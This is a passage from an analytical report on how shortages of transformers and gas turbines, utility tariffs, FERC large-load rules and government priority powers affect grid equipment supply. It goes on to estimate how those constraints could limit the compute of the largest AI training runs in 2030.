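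Much of what these utilities buy is for data centres. Webb reports that utilities are looking for turbines, power lines and transformers to serve data centres. *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026) reports that Southern, Georgia Power's parent company, has signed contracts to supply 17 GW to large customers. One of these contracts is for a 3.2 GW OpenAI data centre near Savannah.

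With the power factor and spare capacity used earlier for a 5 GW campus, the Savannah site needs about 17 transformers of 300 MVA. If OpenAI ordered them directly, Georgia Power would need 17 fewer, and no other customer would have to wait longer. Any estimate that counts every direct AI purchase as a utility's loss is therefore too high.

AI buyers also help pay for new factories, through higher prices, deposits and large orders. Foley & Lardner reports that manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to transformer production in North America since 2023. Siemens Energy's new plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, is due to start production in early 2027 and eventually make 57 large transformers a year, enough for two 5 GW campuses. Utility demand would have justified some of this investment without AI buyers. The benefits will come too late for a utility that needs a transformer in 2027.

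### Tariffs that make large customers pay

An electricity tariff is the approved set of prices and conditions for a class of customers. Ordinary tariffs spread the cost of expanding the grid over everyone, because expansion used to benefit everyone. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that the same rules now make the public pay for infrastructure that serves a few very rich companies.

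The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* reports that connecting data centres to existing transmission lines in seven states served by PJM cost $4.3 billion in 2024, which utilities spread over all their customers. Many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, often including new transformers on the data centre's property. With a 7 percent return and a 40-year life, the $4.3 billion adds about $410 million to the first year's bills.

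Some states now have special tariffs for large customers. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio that makes new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Bisnow reported that Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky had by then adopted similar rates or were considering them. Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* predicts more agreements in which customers that need over 100 megawatts pay for their connection in advance.

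These tariffs mainly determine who pays. Even if a developer covers the full cost of its substation, the factory still makes the same transformers for the same site.

These rules can also affect who gets equipment by discouraging requests for power from projects that may never exist. Suppose a minimum charge covered 85 percent of the whole electricity bill of a 1 GW campus, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer that used no power would still owe about $520 million a year. A company with $16 billion a year of computing to sell will accept that risk, but a speculator with land but no tenant probably won't. If speculators withdraw their requests, utilities can order fewer transformers and turbines for demand that never arrives.

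Removing doubtful projects from demand forecasts could free more equipment than any rule about who pays for a substation. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts of power supplies to make up for its shortfall. After its utilities reduced their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If the other 6,170 megawatts had all come from new gas plants, those plants would have needed nearly a third of a year's gas turbine production at GE Vernova. However, some of the power would have come from other sources, and tariffs may not have caused the lower forecasts.

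Contracts that reward flexibility can also reduce the need for equipment. OpenAI's contract for the Savannah site includes 1 GW of demand that OpenAI can cut when the grid is under strain. This is the first such provision Southern has written into a data-centre contract. The site still needs its transformers, but Southern should need up to 1 GW less generating capacity for peak hours, which could leave more turbines for other buyers.

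### Federal rules on connecting large customers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission. States regulate retail sales and decide where power plants can go. Data centres have traditionally been retail customers, so they have mostly fallen under state regulation.

FERC claimed a larger role on 18 June 2026, when it issued separate orders to six regional grid operators whose territories cover nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules for large customers or propose new ones (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The orders generally define a large customer as a new one that draws at least 50 megawatts at its peak and connects at more than 69 kV. A national rule would probably have taken two to five years, according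 to the American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*.

FERC wants most of the operators to finish connection studies in 60 to 90 days. It also wants customers to make larger financial commitments as their projects advance, which should discourage speculative requests. Under a proposed cost recovery agreement, the company that buys transmission service for a data centre would commit to a minimum payment towards grid upgrades. This would give other customers some protection from the bill if, for example, a utility built a $100 million substation and the data centre never opened.

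That protection has limits. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM didn't settle how to divide the cost of wider network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

PJM's own plans have also had setbacks. In September, it postponed its special purchase of power supplies after FERC approved only part of the plan, because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). On 9 October, FERC rejected most of a separate plan that would have let PJM cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

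The main grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November, three months after the original 60-day deadline. PJM now wants to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators proposed rules on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost disclosure. At the start of December 2026 these were still proposals, so the orders had not yet changed much for a company trying to connect a campus.

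None of these rules would determine which customer a manufacturer serves first. They might even increase competition for equipment. If a connection study takes three months instead of several years, more campuses will be ready for transformers at the same time. FERC also encouraged operators to study a large customer together with a new power plant nearby, and to let that plant start supplying the customer before the ordinary connection process ends. Such a rule would help developers that already have turbines and give the others another reason to bid for them.

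Other parts of the orders could ease the shortage. FERC wants operators to consider advanced conductors and devices that get more capacity out of existing lines. It also encourages service for customers willing to use less power when the grid is strained. Both would reduce the number of new lines, substations and power plants the grid needs.

### Company pledges

AI companies have responded to anger over electricity bills by promising to cover their own costs. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to pay for the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new generation they need, and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve their data centres.

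The pledge is voluntary. A company that breaks it may face criticism but no automatic penalty, so customers have firmer protection when a state writes the same terms into a tariff or contract.

Even if a company keeps the promise in full, other customers still bear the higher equipment prices caused by competition from AI developers. Suppose a utility is replacing 20 old transformers, and that competition has raised the price of each new one from $10 million to $12 million. The utility pays an extra $40 million for equipment that has nothing to do with data centres. A developer can pay all of its own connection costs without covering any of that $40 million. This is the premium Dvorkin describes, and large-load tariffs don't normally cover it either.

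Developers' promise to supply new generation could also make displacement worse. A developer that might have used a utility's existing plants has to add capacity instead, and if it chooses gas, it joins the queue for turbines. The promise better protects the utility's customers from paying for the developer's electricity, but another power company may wait longer for its own plant.

### Government powers to set priorities

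The federal government could override the highest bid under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others when necessary for national defence. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy supplies and the protection of critical infrastructure.

If the government gave a utility's transformer order a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, an American factory would have to build that transformer ahead of unrated orders, including one from an AI developer that had paid a large deposit. The act also protects the manufacturer from damages claims if complying delays other customers' orders, which removes one of the main reasons a factory wouldn't normally give away a slot it had already sold.

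President Biden applied the act to transformers in June 2022, but under a different part of it, which lets the government help pay for more production. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so the government may not have them when a shortage gets worse.

The federal grid support that Tuddenham describes in November 2026 is all funding, including $1.9 billion that the Department of Energy committed in September to 31 projects to get more power out of existing lines. She mentions no priority orders for transformers, and an order that delayed deliveries to paying customers would probably have attracted attention.

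A priority order would also have practical limits. Many of the largest transformers come from abroad, and the US government can't make a Korean factory change its production schedule. Moving one utility up the queue also delays other buyers, possibly including other utilities. Priority orders would therefore suit an emergency, such as replacing transformers after a storm, much better than a shortage lasting several years.

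The priority rating would not necessarily favour utilities either. A government that regards AI as vital to national security could give it to a training campus. The developer would then move ahead of utilities without outbidding them.

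## What equipment supply implies for the largest training runs of 2030

Scarce equipment limits how much computing developers can power for the largest AI models. Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI.

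The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest runs would pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029 and reach 5 × 10²⁹ in mid-2030, a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

The size of a run is the product of four quantities:

*training FLOP = power × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × duration*

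A watt is one joule per second, so the first two terms give the campus's maximum computing rate. Utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for one another.

At Newkirk and colleagues' 1.31 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a 1 GW campus has room for about 763,000 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format developers have used to train most recent models. If they run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, they complete:

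*763,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

Chips also get more efficient. Epoch AI found that the number of operations a training chip can do per joule rose 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the computation a gigawatt can support would grow 5.6-fold from 2023 to 2030. A gigawatt in 2030 would then support a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 5 GW would support 7 × 10²⁸, and 10 GW would support 1.5 × 10²⁹. Under these assumptions, even 10 GW falls well short of the mid-2030 trend.

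### Checking the assumptions

The figure of 1.31 kilowatts per chip is on the low side. Epoch AI's 2024 study used 1.7 kilowatts, a peak figure that includes all the supporting equipment. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips gives 1.4 kilowatts for an H100. The figures differ partly because peak use is higher than typical use. Newkirk and colleagues note that servers average only 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum during a long run. At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, the gigawatt of H100s would perform 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10²⁷.

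Today's campuses use more power per unit of computing than the efficiency trend predicts. Three years of 1.28-fold annual gains should have cut the power needed for one H100's worth of computing to about 0.62 kilowatts by 2026. Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts of IT power, or 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts each after adding 20 to 40 percent for cooling.

Newer chips should close much of that gap. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Hyperion's first phase would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. Its 1,632 megawatts of IT power, plus 20 percent for cooling, would come to 0.53 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If efficiency then improved 1.28-fold a year for two more years, a gigawatt would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP per 100 days in 2030, about a quarter less than the first estimate.

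Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could more than make up the difference, because chips do about twice as many operations per second on them. Some developers already train partly in 8 bits. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, warns that the full doubling may not appear in practice, because less precise arithmetic can make training worse or leave more of the chips' capacity unused. With the full doubling, a gigawatt would yield about 2.1 × 10²⁸ operations. The original 1.5 × 10²⁸ is therefore a reasonable middle figure.

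Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) calculates that 10 GW could run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a combined 2 × 10²² operations a second. That is about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which the GB200 reaches only in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, a 100-day run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the 2030 figure for the same power. A developer that filled its campus with chips in 2025 would therefore have a much smaller training run in 2030 than one that waited for newer chips. A campus built in phases will have a mix of older and newer chips.

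Utilisation and duration add more uncertainty. A utilisation of 40 percent is at the top of the 30 to 40 percent range that EPRI considers typical, but runs could last much longer than 100 days. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B. EPRI's assumptions would bring frontier runs to about 200 days by 2030, which would double the FLOP of a 100-day run without requiring more transformers.

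### What the forecasts assume about equipment

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030, and it expected power to run short before chips. It estimated that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a network of linked sites with 2 to 45 GW could support 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The study's figure for 5 GW is 2 × 10²⁹, nearly three times the 7 × 10²⁸ calculated above. Epoch AI assumed 8-bit arithmetic and a run of more than 300 days, which together would raise our figure about sixfold. It also assumed higher power per chip and a smaller efficiency gain, which offset part of that increase.

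Epoch AI used forecasts from utilities and analysts to estimate that American data centres could reach 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW of that available for AI. It assumed that the largest company would hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, which gives about 8 GW. The calculation did not include a separate limit on the supply of transformers or turbines.

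AI capacity has since grown much faster than utilities had forecast, even though equipment was scarce throughout. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If half of that was in the United States, the share EPRI assumes, the country was halfway to the study's 2030 figure.

EPRI's 2025 forecast started from demand instead of supply. It calculates the growth in power by dividing the growth in computing by the growth in duration and in efficiency. For example, if computing grows fourfold a year, runs get 26 percent longer and chips become 40 percent more efficient, power has to grow:

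*4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27-fold a year*

EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly because developers want to release new models quickly. That raises the projected growth in power to between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year, which would put the largest run at between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. The paper did not model limits on power supply, and it says it's unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by then, even across several sites. The range is therefore an estimate of the power developers would need to stay on trend, not of how much they will get.

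The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) repeats EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW but expresses more confidence about supply. It concludes that American efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centres in different regions will likely be enough to power runs of around 10 GW, so energy probably won't stop computing from growing this decade. That conclusion depends on linking sites, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build a 10 GW campus. The report also lists energy production among the constraints for which evidence is limited, and gives no estimate of how many transformers or turbines the runs would need.

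Epoch AI argued in 2025, however, that bigger projects take longer to build. OpenAI probably had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer build times would delay that cluster to about 2035.

That estimate allowed two to three years to build a very large power plant, which looks optimistic if the plant still needs heavy-duty turbines. But the argument applies mainly to the total computing a company owns. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers used a larger share of their chips for them.

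Epoch AI's later work focuses less on power and more on the total supply of computing. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the leading developers can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but will then grow only as fast as the industry. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the fourfold trend in training runs.

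### What a delay does to the largest run

Suppose the largest possible training run is on track to grow fourfold each year. If equipment shortages delayed every large campus by a year, developers in June 2030 would have only the computing they had planned for June 2029, and their largest run would be a quarter of the size expected from the trend. With a six-month delay it would be half the expected size, and with a three-month delay about 70 percent.

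There is no clear sign of such a delay yet. By the same formula, the computing capacity at Colossus 2 in late November 2026 could support a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times as much as Grok 4 used. That is enough to keep up with fourfold annual growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025, which would require a little under 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. But several companies share Colossus 2, and developers have disclosed little about recent runs, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used that much on one model.

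The loss is also much smaller if only one campus is late. In Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, Meta's Hyperion campus sets the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million about six weeks earlier. If Hyperion slipped by a year, Meta would suffer badly, but the record would be only about 5 percent lower. A shortage has to delay several developers at once to have much effect on the world's largest run.

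Some late equipment wouldn't delay training. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a campus that starts on its own gas generators and batteries after about 24 months. A 300 MVA main transformer follows at around 36 months, and grid power at 48 to 60. If construction began in January 2027 and the transformer came a year late, in January 2031, the grid connection still wouldn't have been ready any earlier, so a 2030 training run could go ahead on the generators as planned.

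A late generator or medium-voltage breaker would be much worse for that campus, because its first phase needs both to run. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend open-air breakers over enclosed switchgear, which takes longer to arrive.

A developer short of power can also train for longer. On a quarter of the power, a run planned for 100 days would take 400 days to use the same number of FLOP, finishing ten months later. EPRI cites an earlier estimate that runs should not exceed 14 to 15 months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a rival could start later with better ones and still finish with a better model. A 400-day run is just within that limit, but a company willing to pay double for transformers to save time would be unlikely to choose it.

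### Linking several campuses

If equipment limits the size of one site, a developer can spread a training run over several. The simplest method is data parallelism. Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of a large batch of training data. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated, and update every copy before the next batch. The network has to be fast enough that the chips spend little time waiting for this exchange.

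Epoch AI analysed a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The example model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the run must average just under 5 seconds per update.

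Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that it would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. Sending the changes takes most of the remaining time, even at 6 petabits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

The fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, excluding chips. Real networks may be more expensive. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Microsoft can also use that fibre for other traffic, and $10 billion would be only 2 percent of the $500 billion that Nvidia estimates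 10 GW of AI infrastructure costs.

Splitting a training run across linked sites takes more transformers than running it on one campus. With the power factor and spare capacity used earlier, a single 10 GW campus needs about 53 transformers of 300 MVA. Twenty-three sites of 435 MW need three each, or 69, because each site needs its own spares. But smaller sites can also use mid-sized transformers, which more factories make, and no single substation can delay the whole run.

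The larger saving is in turbines, because a developer that can use spare capacity in many places needs far fewer new heavy-duty ones. Epoch AI placed its 23 sites near existing gas plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. It doubts that these plants could provide that much, but cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if those data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

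Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia's test model had 340 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth the size of the one in Epoch AI's example, and nobody has shown publicly that training across separate sites works at 10 GW.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large site as long as they can get enough power for it. Splitting a run across many sites creates more places where it can fail, and the developer needs permits for dozens of sites and for fibre across state lines. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry.

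The example covers only pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of data and the chips must synchronise constantly. Much of the computing for new models now goes into generating practice problems and attempted solutions, which separate sites can do with little communication. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that this shift away from pretraining will continue. If it does, a limit on one campus will constrain the whole run less.

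These networks are private fibre links between large data centres. Volunteers have also trained models over the public internet, but Epoch AI thinks such projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power to compete with the leading developers this decade.

### Competition for the same chips

Linking sites lets a developer train a model with more power than any one site can supply, but the developer's total chips and electricity still limit the run. The developer also needs chips for inference (running finished models for customers) and for experiments that help researchers decide what to train next. According to Epoch AI, training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI's power in 2025.

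OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 GW in 2027. A developer with 12 GW in 2030 would have 4 GW for training if it used a third of its capacity, or 9.6 GW if it used the 80 percent that Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed. The share used for training could therefore change the size of the run by a factor of 2.4 without any extra grid equipment.

Inference increasingly competes with training for computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing. That month, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, which had some of the largest training sites in the world, decided that part of their computing was worth more to a rival with more customers.

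A national equipment shortage can shrink the largest run even if its developer has plenty of equipment. When computing is scarce, customers pay more for it, so the developer gives up more revenue for each day it spends training. At the H100 rental price used earlier, renting out 5 GW of computing for 100 days would bring in about $22 billion, more than two-fifths of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. If the shortage doubled rental prices, the developer would give up about $44 billion and might prefer to train a smaller model.

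The world's total AI computing capacity will matter more as training runs grow. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5 percent of that capacity while it lasts. So far, runs have been able to grow much faster than total capacity by taking a larger share of it. If runs grew fourfold a year and total capacity grew 2.5-fold, the share would reach about 26 percent after five years. If runs also became 15 percent longer each year, the share would be about 13 percent, since a longer run needs fewer chips at once for the same amount of computation.

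At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing for all its work. To keep the largest training runs growing on trend through 2030, a developer would have to put at least that large a share into a single run. It could divert chips from serving customers or grow much faster than the rest of the industry. Otherwise, the largest run would start to grow at about the same rate as the total supply of AI computing.

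In 2025, a shortage of grid equipment could slow the total buildout without affecting the largest training run, because that run needed so little of the total. By 2030, a slower buildout would probably also make the largest run smaller, which weakens the case for separating the two claims in the dispute.

### Three outcomes for 2030

The size of the largest training runs in 2030 depends heavily on who gets the equipment. For a rough comparison, suppose American AI data centres reach 50 GW that year, as EPRI expects, and a developer can put half its capacity into one run.

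In the first outcome, one developer outbids the others and holds 20 GW, or 40 percent of the total, which is the top of the range that Epoch AI's 2024 study gave for one company's share of AI chips. Its capacity includes a 6 GW campus, the size of the full Hyperion plan. In the second, five developers have 10 GW each and the largest campus reaches 4 GW. In the third, utilities and other buyers keep most of their production slots, which leaves AI developers with only 35 GW, or 7 GW each. The largest campus is then Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the biggest that Epoch AI now tracks, at 2.7 GW including cooling.

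| Outcome | Largest campus | 100-day run on that campus | Power for a linked run | 100-day linked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer outbids the rest | 6 GW | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10 GW | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Five developers split the supply | 4 GW | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 GW | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Utilities keep their slots | 2.7 GW | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 GW | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The shares and campus sizes are guesses, but the largest linked run is only about three times the smallest, a difference that fourfold annual growth would cover in about nine months. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could matter as much as whether one developer outbids all the others.

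If training got the full gains from 8-bit precision and ran for 200 days, every figure in the table would be almost three times as high. The developer that outbid the rest could then train a model with more than 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the trend for mid-2030. The largest linked run would be seven or eight months behind trend if five developers split the supply, and ten or eleven months behind if utilities kept their slots.

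The first outcome is the hardest to achieve, because few turbine slots are left before 2031 and rival developers could bid almost as much. The winner would also need a reason to use 10 GW for a single model. At the H100 rental price, it would give up about $88 billion of revenue during a 200-day run on that scale. A company with that much equipment might well train a smaller model and sell the rest of its computing capacity.

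The third outcome may be too pessimistic about AI. A utility that keeps its turbine slot often uses the turbine to supply data centres, as Georgia Power plans to do, so AI developers would not lose all that capacity. Even a 100-day linked run at 3.5 GW, without the favourable assumptions, would use about 100 times as much computing as training Grok 4 did.
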